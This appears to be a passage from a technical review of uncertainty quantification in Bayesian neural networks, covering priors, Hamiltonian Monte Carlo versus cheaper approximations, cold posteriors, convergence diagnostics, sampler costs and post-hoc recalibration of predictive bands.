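As the Sandia results suggested, much of a band's width in a gap between observations comes from the prior and the size of the network. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, used a common set-up for their regression tests: one hidden layer of 50 units and a normal prior with variance 1 on every weight. The units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If the biases have the same prior, the variance of f(x) before any training is

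50 × (x² + 1)/2 + 1

Here x² + 1 is the variance of each unit's input, and the ReLU halves the input's mean square. The standard deviation of f is therefore about 5 at x = 0 and 21 at x = 4. One of the curves the network had to learn, 0.1x³, stays within ±6.4 over the whole range. With 500 units, the standard deviation at x = 4 would be 65.

Radford Neal's remedy from the 1990s is to divide the prior variance of the output weights by the number of units. The standard deviation at x = 4 is then about 3 for a network of any width.

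Izmailov and colleagues found that the prior mattered little for classifiers. Over a wide range of prior variances, their Bayesian networks beat ordinarily trained networks at classifying photographs and film reviews. Three shapes of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the reviews. But the test examples resembled the training examples, so these results don't show that the prior is harmless in gaps in the training data.

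### Good scores from poor posteriors

Yao and colleagues asked whether good test scores indicate an accurate posterior. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) for 50,000 iterations, treated the result as the exact posterior, and compared it with ten methods that need less computation. Every method received the true noise level, so the bands differed only in their averages and model uncertainty.

One dataset followed the cubic 0.1x³ with noise of 0.5 and had no training points between −1 and 1. The other followed −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) with noise of 0.2 and had only two training points between −2 and 2. The table shows HMC and four of the ten methods. Probabilistic backpropagation passes means and variances through the network instead of sampling, and SGLD is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

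| Method | Cubic: log-likelihood | Cubic: mean width | Sine: log-likelihood | Sine: mean width | Sine: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 1.79 | 86% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 2.62 | 86% |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 1.37 | 75% |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 1.50 | 84% |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 0.81 | 32% |

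These five methods rank in exactly opposite orders on the two datasets by log-likelihood, where higher is better. On the cubic, seven of the ten approximations scored better than HMC. The curve passes smoothly through the gap, so a method could ignore the missing data without hurting its score. Probabilistic backpropagation scored best, with a band barely wider than the noise band, which is 1.96 wide. On the sine data it again added almost no model uncertainty, but its average prediction was far off and it scored worst.

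Yao and colleagues judged stochastic gradient HMC's predictions the most similar to those of HMC, yet it had the lowest score on the cubic. They conclude that such scores don't separate whether the model suits the data from whether the method has found the model's posterior.

The cubic test seems to have compared the bands with the curve itself rather than with noisy outcomes. Some of the reported root-mean-square errors are as low as 0.12, which is impossible if the test outcomes contain noise of 0.5. Comparison with the curve would also explain why HMC and all ten approximations had 100% coverage. With noisy outcomes the scores would be lower, but the narrow bands would probably still do better than the others.

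Classifiers can also be well calibrated without becoming more uncertain where data is lacking. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods on two overlapping classes with known true probabilities. All six gave well-calibrated probabilities, but none of the four deep-learning methods, which included an ensemble, dropout and evidential learning, was consistently more uncertain far from the training data.

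### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on large networks

Small test problems don't show what the posterior of a large network looks like, so Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on image and text classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each, and kept 240. They left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image, because it has no clear meaning as a likelihood. They also replaced batch normalization, which makes the prediction for one example depend on the others in its batch.

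HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than every alternative on CIFAR-10, on its 100-class version and on the film reviews. The alternatives included deep ensembles of 50 networks. The result changed when the researchers corrupted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as adding noise:

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary test images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
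| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC lost nearly 19 percentage points and did no better than a single network. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, traces the weakness to directions in weight space that the training data do not constrain. Suppose 100 of a linear model's inputs are always zero in training. Their weights don't affect the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior, which might have a standard deviation of 1. If all 100 inputs are 0.1 at test time, they add a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 to the prediction. With noise of 0.2, the predictive band becomes about five times as wide as the noise band. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls the same weights to zero, so its predictions don't change.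 Whether the extra width is a fault depends on whether those inputs affect the outcome.

HMC also had no clear advantage in calibration. HMC, the ensembles and the other approximations had similar expected calibration errors, and on CIFAR-10 the ensembles and variational inference had the best calibration curves. HMC's confidence was usually lower than its accuracy. Ries and colleagues found much the same for MCMC in their classification test.

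On the five small regression datasets, HMC usually had a higher log-likelihood than the alternatives, often by a wide margin. That comparison did not include deep ensembles. HMC's higher log-likelihood may come from better predicted averages, better noise estimates or better model uncertainty.

### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that Bayesian networks predicted better when they deliberately departed from Bayes' rule. They sampled from

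p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated around the best-fitting weights, as if each observation had occurred 1/T times. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, while temperatures below 0.1 gave clear improvements. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

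If the model and the sampler were both right, no temperature should do better on average than T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues therefore looked for a fault in each. They generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that the model was correct by construction, and found that T = 1 was best for both HMC and their small-batch sampler. On real images, another temperature still did better after they changed the batch size or the prior variance, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. They suspected the prior but did not establish the cause.

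Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code and found that the effect disappeared without data augmentation. With HMC on the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried. Kapoor and colleagues then explained why augmentation matters. If the sampler draws at random from K altered copies of an image, its long-run distribution contains the likelihood of each copy raised to the power 1/K. If the network's predictions for the copies are unrelated, the original image counts for only 1/K of an observation, and a temperature of 1/K restores its weight. In their experiments, the best temperature was near 1 with simple flips, 0.01 to 0.1 with random crops, which have about 100 possible versions, and 0.0001 or less with a more varied scheme.

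Augmentation can't be the only cause of the effect. Kapoor and colleagues discuss work by Noci and others, who produced the effect without augmentation by training on a subset of the data. Nabarro and others gave augmentation a valid likelihood by averaging the network's outputs over the augmented copies, and the effect remained.

Other explanations concern label noise. Laurence Aitchison pointed out in 2020 that curators often keep an image only if several people agree on its label. If H people must agree, the probability of the label is p^H instead of p, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/H. Adlam, Snoek and Smith argued in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that common priors imply far more label noise than such datasets contain.

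Kapoor and colleagues put numbers on this argument. Suppose that all possible sets of class probabilities for an image are equally likely beforehand. After one observed label among C classes, the expected probability of that label is 2/(C + 1), or about 2% with 100 classes. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T is like observing the label 1/T times, so the expected probability becomes

(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

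which is 50.5% at T = 0.01. Their alternative, the noisy Dirichlet model, states directly that each training image almost certainly belongs to one class. On CIFAR-10, the usual model worked best at T = 0.001, while the noisy Dirichlet model did about equally well at every temperature, even with augmentation. When they added wrong labels on purpose, the best temperature changed with the amount of label noise.

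Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a failure of the usual classification likelihood to represent label noise. But a classifier can output a probability close to 100%, so the likelihood doesn't rule out clean labels. The 2% comes from assuming that all class probabilities are equally likely and from treating each image separately. Kapoor and colleagues also note that the noisy Dirichlet model is equivalent to the usual likelihood with a different prior. Their explanation is therefore closer to Adlam and colleagues' than the dispute over likelihoods and priors suggests.

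### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

The newest explanation applies even when the model is correct. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with the correct noise and prior. They proved that under standard variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, the predictive variance at the training inputs is on average at least as large as the exact one. This is surprising because the same approximation underestimates the spread of individual weights.

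A version of the earlier example with 100 observations and noise of 0.2 shows how both can be true. Replace the unknown mean with (w₁ + … + w_P)/√P, where each weight has a prior variance of 1. The data determine the sum of the weights precisely but say nothing about how it divides among them. Independent weights can't represent that, and the approximation compromises by giving each weight a variance of 1/(1 + 2,500/P). The predictive bands are:

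| Number of weights P | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.394 | ±0.396 |
| 100 | ±0.394 | ±0.549 |
| 1,024 | ±0.394 | ±1.127 |

With 1,024 weights, the band is almost three times too wide even though the noise level is exactly right. A temperature of about 0.0014 would correct it. The data provide no information about an input that reverses the sign of half the terms, and the exact band there is about ±2.0. The approximation still gives ±1.127, so here it needs a temperature above 1.

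Odgers and colleagues found this pattern on standard regression datasets with 500 fixed basis functions. Cooling brought the approximation closer to the exact posterior on familiar inputs, but matching it on unfamiliar inputs always required higher temperatures, often above 1. Their evidence for neural networks is only preliminary. On data from a sine curve, a network with layers of 512 units had much wider credible bands than one with layers of 16.

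In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets, using four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The shape of the prior made little difference. Variational inference had a strong cold posterior effect, while methods that train a set of networks and push their weights apart had almost none. Data augmentation can't explain the strong effect in variational inference, because the study didn't use any. Earlier work with small-batch MCMC had found that heavy-tailed priors could weaken the effect, so the influence of the prior may depend on the method.

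These results show that a poor approximation alone can make cooling useful. They don't show whether cooling is ever needed for exact posteriors of large networks, because Cheng and colleagues did not test HMC. The runs by Izmailov and colleagues remain the best evidence on that question, but they varied the temperature in full only on the film reviews. Outside standard classification, *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors also performed better in Bayesian Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to estimate the value of its actions.

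Statistical theory suggests that temperature should matter less as data accumulate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that raising the likelihood to a power has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples. In the example with 100 observations and one unknown mean, T = 0.1 narrows the credible band from ±0.039 to ±0.012 but the predictive band only from ±0.394 to ±0.392. The proof applies when the posterior has concentrated, which may not happen in a network with more weights than examples. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, give conditions under which the posterior stays reliable when the data determine the power, but these conditions are for powers below 1, which correspond to warm posteriors.

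In regression, cooling can't correct a wrong noise term. Raising a normal likelihood to the power 1/T affects the weights the same way as replacing the noise variance σ² with Tσ². If a user sets σ to 0.4 when the true noise is 0.2, a temperature of 0.25 makes the network fit the data as if σ were 0.2, but the predictive band still adds noise of 0.4 and stays about twice as wide as it should be. If the sampler estimates σ from the two-halves data, cooling only concentrates the posterior for σ more tightly around 0.224.

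## What do the methods cost, and when have they converged?

In the 2020 comparison of stochastic and Bayesian networks, the Bayesian network ran for 20 million MCMC steps on the cubic test, and the stochastic neural network (SNN) trained for 200,000 gradient steps. This hundredfold difference in step counts is not a direct measure of relative computation, because the two methods use their steps for different purposes. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights and can stop when further steps no longer improve the loss. A Markov chain has converged once its position amounts to a random draw from the posterior, and it must then keep running to produce the draws that are its output.

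Each SNN step used one training example, while a random-walk Metropolis step calculates the likelihood of the whole dataset. With 1,000 examples, 20 million Metropolis steps would run the network 20 billion times. A gradient takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a single run, so the 200,000 SNN steps would take about as much arithmetic as 600,000 runs. Metropolis would then need about 33,000 times as much arithmetic as the SNN, though only 100 times as many steps.

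Gradient evaluations are a better unit than steps, provided that every gradient covers the same amount of data. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), for example, reports budgets of one million and ten million gradient evaluations per chain. Counting passes over the data accounts for differences in batch size. In the later SNN test on a noisy sine wave, Archibald and colleagues took eight million steps with 10,000 observations, which is 800 passes if each step used one observation. Wall-clock time measures how long the user waits (285 seconds on a laptop processor in that test), but it depends on the hardware and on how many chains run in parallel.

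### How many independent draws?

None of these units measures how much a chain has learned about the posterior, because successive positions are correlated. Let ρₖ be the correlation between positions k steps apart. The autocorrelation time is

τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

and the effective sample size (ESS) of S steps is S/τ. An average over the S steps is then about as precise as an average over S/τ independent draws.

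The samples for the Bayesian network in the cubic test were the last million steps of its Markov chain. If the chain's autocorrelation time was 10,000 steps, those samples were equivalent to 100 independent draws. The paper doesn't report the autocorrelation time, but 10,000 would not be unusual, because a random walk whose steps are a hundredth of the posterior's width needs about 100² = 10,000 steps to cross it.

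A hundred independent draws are enough for predictive bands near plentiful data, as long as they come from the whole posterior. They leave each limit of a credible band off by about 14% of the half-width, but in the earlier example with 100 observations, model uncertainty makes up only 1% of the predictive variance, so this error barely affects the predictive band. If the chain also samples the noise level, which 100 observations determine to within about 7%, averaging over 100 draws adds an error of only 0.7%.

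ESS can't confirm that they do. A chain that never leaves one of two equally probable peaks can have a high ESS, because the calculation uses only the places it visited. The usual check is to start several chains in different places and compare them with a statistic called R-hat. For long chains it is approximately

R̂ = √(1 + B/W)

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. Two chains with averages of −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have B = 2 and W = 0.25, so R̂ is 3. Common cut-offs are 1.1 and, more recently, 1.01. At 1.1 the chains' averages still differ from one another by a standard deviation 46% as large as the spread within a chain, and at 1.01 by 14%. Even an R̂ of exactly 1 is not proof, since all the chains may have missed the same peak.

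### Check the predictions, not the weights

For neural networks, R̂ can also fail in the opposite direction and be high when the chains agree, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function. A layer of 16 units has 16! equivalent orderings, or about 21 trillion. Suppose two chains have found the same function with two units swapped, so that one weight averages 2 in the first chain and −2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. R̂ for that weight is 28, although the two chains make identical predictions.

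Izmailov and colleagues saw this pattern in their long HMC runs. Most R̂ values for the class probabilities on test examples were close to 1, for both the photographs and the film reviews. Most weights also had low R̂ values, but enough had very high ones to show that the chains were sampling different regions of weight space.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) likewise calculates R̂ separately for the prediction at each test point. Tracking one overall score, such as the root-mean-square error, takes less computation, but that score doesn't measure the uncertainty of the predictions and can be the same for chains that disagree widely. For example, if one chain predicts 0.3 too high everywhere and another 0.3 too low, both have a root-mean-square error of 0.3.

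Checks on predictions have limits too. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who argue for wider use of sampling in *Position*, warn that these checks can give chains good scores just for being alike. They call better convergence tests for Bayesian networks an open problem, and concede that nobody can guarantee that a large network will converge with a realistic amount of computation. For noise bands, it makes sense to calculate R̂ for the noise output σ(x) as well as the average f(x), and to include inputs in gaps in the data, because chains may agree only on f, and only where the data determine it.

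### Three parts of the sampling error

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* divides the error of a sampled prediction into three parts. Initialization error remains while the chains depend on their starting points. Monte Carlo error comes from having a finite number of draws, and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the effective sample size (ESS). Discretization error comes from simulating the motion in finite steps, which changes the distribution the chain samples.

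A longer chain reduces the first two errors but not the third. For example, if HMC samples a single weight with a standard normal posterior and skips the accept-or-reject step, the weight's long-run variance is 1/(1 − ε²/4) instead of 1, where ε is the step size. The standard deviation is then 15% too large with a step size of 1, 3% too large with 0.5, and 0.8% too large with 0.25. Halving the step size doubles the number of gradient evaluations needed to cover the same distance but removes about three quarters of the error.

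The accept-or-reject step removes all discretization error, but it slows sampling more in larger networks. The energy error accumulates over all the weights, so a larger network needs smaller steps to keep the same acceptance rate. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* therefore omits the accept-or-reject step and controls the step size instead, on the assumption that in a neural network the other two errors are larger than the discretization error.

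### Starting from trained networks

The resulting method, MILE, first trains a deep ensemble, usually of 12 mean-variance networks in the regression tests. Each trained network is the starting point of one chain, which greatly reduces the initialization error. The chain then follows microcanonical dynamics, in which the weights move at a constant speed and the gradient changes only their direction. Small random turns keep the chain from settling into a fixed path. Exact simulation would keep a certain energy constant, so the software uses fluctuations in that energy to measure the discretization error and set the step size.

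Each chain has 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two gradients per step, for a total of 120,000 gradients. The comparison method used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) from the same kind of starting points, with 100 warm-up draws and 1,000 retained draws. Under its default limit, NUTS may take up to 1,024 gradients per draw, or up to about 1.1 million in all.

The main tests used six standard regression datasets and networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. Each table cell lists the results for the deep ensemble, NUTS and MILE, in that order. The calibration error is the root-mean-square gap, in percentage points, between stated and actual coverage at the 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% levels. The times for NUTS and MILE are in addition to the ensemble's.

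| Dataset | Root-mean-square error | Log-likelihood | Calibration error | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.309 / 0.214 / 0.206 | 0.02 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 7.7 / 8.3 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 2.3 / 0.8 |
| Bike sharing | 0.251 / 0.242 / 0.236 | 0.39 / 0.63 / 0.65 | 12.5 / 8.0 / 8.1 | 5.7 / 48.3 / 5.4 |
| Concrete | 0.304 / 0.273 / 0.250 | −0.07 / 0.30 / 0.34 | 6.6 / 5.0 / 6.8 | 0.3 / 1.6 / 0.8 |
| Energy | 0.120 / 0.045 / 0.034 | 1.23 / 2.07 / 2.30 | 21.5 / 3.2 / 6.1 | 0.4 / 1.1 / 0.8 |
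| Protein | 0.742 / 0.703 / 0.702 | −1.02 / −0.76 / −0.75 | 5.4 / 5.6 / 5.7 | 12.4 / 152.9 / 19.5 |
| Yacht | 0.081 / 0.083 / 0.033 | 1.62 / 2.67 / 2.86 | 25.3 / 18.8 / 13.3 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.6 |

MILE had a better log-likelihood and a more accurate mean than the ensemble on every dataset, and at least matched NUTS. On the two largest datasets, it sampled about eight or nine times as fast as NUTS. Part of that speed-up depends on how NUTS was set up. In the further tests of larger networks and datasets, NUTS nearly always came close to its limit of 1,024 gradients per draw, so the limit often stopped its paths before they turned back. With a longer warm-up, NUTS might have needed fewer gradients.

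Calibration improved less consistently. Sampling clearly helped on the bike-sharing and energy data, but made no real difference on the airfoil and protein data. Small test sets cannot explain the remaining gaps, at least on the bike-sharing and protein data, where chance would account for less than one percentage point. On those two datasets the samplers' bands tended to be slightly too wide. Heavy-tailed noise is one possible explanation. If the true noise followed the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom from the previous section, a model with normal noise would have a calibration error of about 6.4 points by this measure even with perfect sampling, so more computation would not reduce it.

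The ensemble also used less computing time than MILE, which first trains the same ensemble and then samples. Sommer and Rügamer, who both worked on MILE, compare the methods on the airfoil data using similar amounts of computation. An ensemble needed 35 members to match the log-likelihood of a single chain, and took longer. They also say that sampling now generally takes about as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. This matches the table for the larger datasets, but on the yacht data sampling took four times as long as training.

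Neither sampler had converged by the textbook criterion. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* splits each chain into four parts and compares them using a version of R̂. The values for MILE were lower than those for NUTS but still well above 1.1. The paper acknowledges that short chains with optimized starts bias the samples. MILE's output is therefore better described as a deep ensemble with local exploration around each member than as a set of draws from the exact posterior. It can still be a good basis for a predictive band, but the band has to be checked on test data.

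### Small batches and millions of weights

MILE calculates every gradient from the full dataset, which rules out large datasets. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* introduces its successor, SMILE, which uses small batches. The randomness of the batches replaces MILE's deliberate random turns. In theory, this leaves the sampled distribution unchanged if the batch noise is equally large in every direction, but in real networks the noise is uneven. SMILE therefore estimates the size of the gradient noise for each weight and rescales the weights to even it out.

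The rescaling removes much, but not all, of the bias. On a stretched ten-dimensional normal distribution with strongly uneven, correlated gradient noise, the squared bias was 0.50 without rescaling and 0.055 with it, compared with 0.0001 for a full-data sampler. The method treats each weight separately, so it can't correct for noise that is correlated between weights.

Its regression results also show how much the choice of measure of computation matters. These are log-likelihoods for small networks, first with the same number of steps as MILE and then with the same number of passes over the data as MILE. SGHMC is a version of stochastic gradient HMC that adapts its step size to each weight.

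| Method | Airfoil, equal steps | Airfoil, equal passes | Energy, equal steps | Energy, equal passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGHMC | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| SMILE with rescaling | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.67 | 2.02 |
| MILE (full data) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The paper concludes that SMILE fully closes the gap to MILE when both make the same number of passes. This conclusion is fair for the airfoil data, where the difference is smaller than the variation between data splits, but on the energy data a difference of 0.19 remains, about three times the variation between splits.

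On larger networks, fixed step sizes made the chains diverge, so SMILE now rejects any step with an unusually large energy error and adjusts the step size as it runs. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a network of 11.2 million weights, it reached 91.4% accuracy and a log-likelihood of −0.26, compared with 90.0% and −0.30 for a deep ensemble. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics with a step size that repeatedly rises and falls, an older method, did equally well. With a 22-million-weight vision transformer, SMILE had the best results of the methods tested, though its accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points above the ensemble's. All of these larger tests, including one on text generation, predicted categories, so they don't show whether sampling can recover a noise band in regression with networks this large.

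Other papers from 2026 explore different ways to avoid full-data gradients. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) changes how the sampler discretizes its motion so that small batches don't destabilize it. In *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026) use a population of weight settings and gradually bring in more data. The samplers in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* can in principle use a single random observation per gradient without bias. This requires an upper bound on how quickly any observation could make the path change direction, and the paper's bound isn't guaranteed to hold for Bayesian networks.

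Sampling also makes every later prediction slower, because the user has to run all the sampled networks. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with recent Bayesian networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. A network with 11.2 million weights takes up about 45 megabytes of storage at standard precision, so 1,000 samples take up about 45 gigabytes. Sommer and Rügamer recommend keeping all the samples on disk and looking for ways to compress them into a smaller set, which they regard as the main unsolved practical problem.

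Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, avoid sampling. They train one network, then use its gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change if each training example counted a little more or less. This approximates a bootstrap without retraining. In their regression tests, they gave every method the same constant noise estimate, so their approach reduces the computation needed to estimate model uncertainty but does not address how to learn the noise.

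### What 66 hours of sampling bought

Pasparakis, Graham-Brady and Shields (2024), in *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response*, trained a convolutional network to predict the stress at each point of a fibre-reinforced composite from an image of its structure. The problem was medium-sized, with 1,000 training images of 128 by 128 pixels. On one A100 graphics processor, HMC took about 66.5 hours, while variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout took about 2 hours each. HMC made 1,000 draws of 300 steps each, so each step took about 0.8 seconds.

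| Method | Mean absolute error | Average standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.386 | 0.169 |
| Variational inference | 0.404 | 0.208 |
| Dropout, most accurate setting | 0.452 | 0.349 |
| Dropout, all 16 settings | 0.452–0.469 | 0.058–0.510 |

The extra 64 hours reduced the error by 5% compared with variational inference and by 15% compared with the best dropout setting. HMC and variational inference placed high uncertainty in similar parts of the image, near the fibres' edges and where stress was high. Dropout's uncertainty varied almost ninefold with the dropout rate and the choice of layers, while its accuracy hardly changed.

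Pasparakis and colleagues use HMC as the reference for judging the other methods' uncertainty, but HMC's own bands look too narrow. Its mean absolute error of 0.386 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.48 if the errors were normal. The HMC predictions had a standard deviation of 0.169, and adding the assumed noise of 0.1 brings that only to about 0.20. By this standard, variational inference and several dropout settings were less overconfident than HMC. The data came from computer simulations with almost no noise, so practically all of the width missing from the HMC bands is model uncertainty.

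The sampler may not have explored enough of the posterior, and a long running time alone would not show that it had. The chain started from a trained network with no warm-up, and the prior was centred on that network's weights. As a convergence check, the paper plots two individual weights over the run. Two weights from a whole convolutional network are weak evidence, and R̂ for the predicted stresses from several chains would have been more informative.

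### Depth and training steps in the SNN

For the SNN, the question of convergence has a partial theoretical answer. Archibald and colleagues treat the N layers as N time steps that divide a fixed interval. They assume, among other things, that the cost is strongly convex, which means that it has a single minimum and curves upwards around it everywhere. Let u_K be the weights and noise sizes after K training steps, and u* the best possible ones for a network with infinitely many layers. The theorem states that

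E‖u_K − u*‖² ≤ C(N/K + 1/N)

for large enough K, where C is an unknown constant. The 1/N term is the error from using a finite number of layers. The N/K term is the training error. It grows with depth because each step estimates the gradient from a single random path, and the variance of that estimate is proportional to the number of layers.

The first term dominates when there are too few training steps, and the second dominates when there are too many, so further training is wasted. The two are equal when K = N², so the number of steps should grow with the square of the depth. Going from 8 layers to 12, for example, takes (12/8)² = 2.25 times as many steps. Under this rule, halving the typical error takes four times as many layers and 16 times as many steps. Each step also passes through four times as many layers, so the total computation increases 64-fold.

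Archibald and colleagues checked the rate on a control problem with a known solution. With 20 to 100 layers and 0.2N² steps, the error fell as predicted. With the depth fixed at 60 layers, extra steps helped at first but then no longer improved the result consistently.

The 2020 comparison with MCMC used 200,000 steps for both its 8-layer and 12-layer networks. If that was the right number for 8 layers, the rule would give 450,000 for 12. But the theorem doesn't cover these networks, because their step size was 1 at every layer, so adding layers lengthened the interval instead of dividing it more finely. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't normally have.

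A second theorem covers networks of fixed depth without assuming convexity. If the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and there is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, the gradient of the training objective tends to zero as training continues. But the gradient can also be zero at a poor local minimum or on a flat stretch. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so users can't work out from it how many more steps a deeper network needs.

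## Can a wrong band be corrected after training?

If a network's bands are all too narrow by the same proportion, a single number can correct them. The engineer runs the finished network on held-out examples, which played no part in training, and then multiplies every predicted standard deviation by

s = √[(1/m) Σ (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² / σ²(xᵢ)]

Here m is the number of held-out examples, and μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The factor s minimizes the Gaussian loss on those examples. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method, and *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula in this form. If the errors are typically twice as large as predicted, s is 2. With normally distributed errors, 200 examples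 are enough to estimate s to within about 5%.

The two-halves data, with noise of 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.3 on the other half, show what the factor can and can't do. Suppose three networks predict the average correctly but get the noise wrong:

| Predicted noise (quiet / noisy) | Factor s | Noise after scaling | Coverage of 95% band after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 95% / 95% |
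| 0.10 / 0.10 | 2.24 | 0.22 / 0.22 | ~100% / 86% |
| 0.15 / 0.05 | 4.27 | 0.64 / 0.21 | ~100% / 84% |

Scaling fully corrects the first network's band because the band already varied correctly across inputs. It can't correct the constant band or the reversed one, because it doesn't change the ratio between the band's widths in the two halves.

Levi and colleagues deliberately produced this failure. They generated outcomes with noise between 0.1 and 1, depending on the input, and replaced the predicted standard deviations with random numbers between 1 and 10. After scaling on 6,000 examples, the predicted standard deviations were still unrelated to the true noise. An older method by Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues, which remaps the stated percentages to match the observed ones, gave the same random bands nearly perfect overall coverage. Scaling worked well when the network had learned a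 useful pattern. For a network that located objects in road scenes, scaling by factors between 1.1 and 1.2 reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error, measured within groups of similar predicted width, from 13–25% to 5–8%.

More flexible corrections can change the pattern. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes sorting predictions into bins by their variance and giving each bin its own corrected value. This would correct the bands of the reversed network, because its two halves fall into different bins, but not those of the constant network, because its predictions all have the same variance. Flexible corrections also need more data. Laves and colleagues tried a small correction network with 16 hidden units, and it tended to overfit the held-out set.

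The factor also doesn't separate noise from the network's own error. Suppose a network correctly estimates the noise at 0.2 but puts its model uncertainty at only 0.02, when its mean is typically off by 0.15. The predicted total is 0.201 and the actual error is 0.25, so s is 1.24. Scaling by s corrects the predictive band, but applying the same factor to the noise term raises it to 0.249, which is 24% too large.

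### Fitting the variance to a finished network

A network trained only on squared error has no pattern of noise to rescale. Jordahn and colleagues add one afterwards. They freeze the network and use the values in its inner layers as inputs to a simple variance output:

σ²(x) = softplus(w · z(x))

where z(x) holds the values in one layer, w the new weights, and softplus is a function that keeps the result positive. They fit w on held-out data, where overfitting hasn't shrunk the residuals. Each layer gets its own variance output, and the final forecast averages the resulting normal distributions, which all have the same mean.

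For comparison, four methods were used to train networks for mean and variance together, and each network was then rescaled on the same held-out data. Rescaling made a large difference on the molecular data. For one energy level, ordinary likelihood training had an average loss of 281 before rescaling and −1.94 after it (lower is better), compared with −1.96 for the new method. The new method had the lowest loss on 10 of the 13 targets, but often by a similarly small margin, so the older methods also did well once trained to convergence and rescaled.

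These scores are weaker evidence about noise than about error. Ten of the targets are computed molecular properties with almost no noise, so their variance outputs were learning where the network makes mistakes. Of the other three, the new method won on ages from photographs, lost to β-NLL on Californian house prices (0.519 against 0.434), and nearly tied on the release years of songs.

The repair needs little data or computation. For predicting one molecular energy, 200 held-out examples were enough for the repaired network to beat the jointly trained ones. Fitting the variance outputs took about an hour on a CPU, whereas training a network took about 16 hours on a GPU. Jordahn and colleagues also applied the method to a published model trained on 100 million molecules, which would be impractical to retrain. With 10,000 held-out examples, the loss fell from 0.29 with a constant variance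 to −1.36 with the fitted variance.

Bramlage and Curio train a second network to predict the variance from the original input and the frozen network's output, so they do not need access to the inner layers. The second network can be trained on data already used to train the first. For estimating depth from photographs, they used about a tenth of the original training data. In their toy example, the output alone was not enough to recover noise that varied with the input. Adding the output to the input provides no new information in principle, because the input determines the output, but it can make errors easier to recognize, especially when the output is a whole image whose structure looks wrong.

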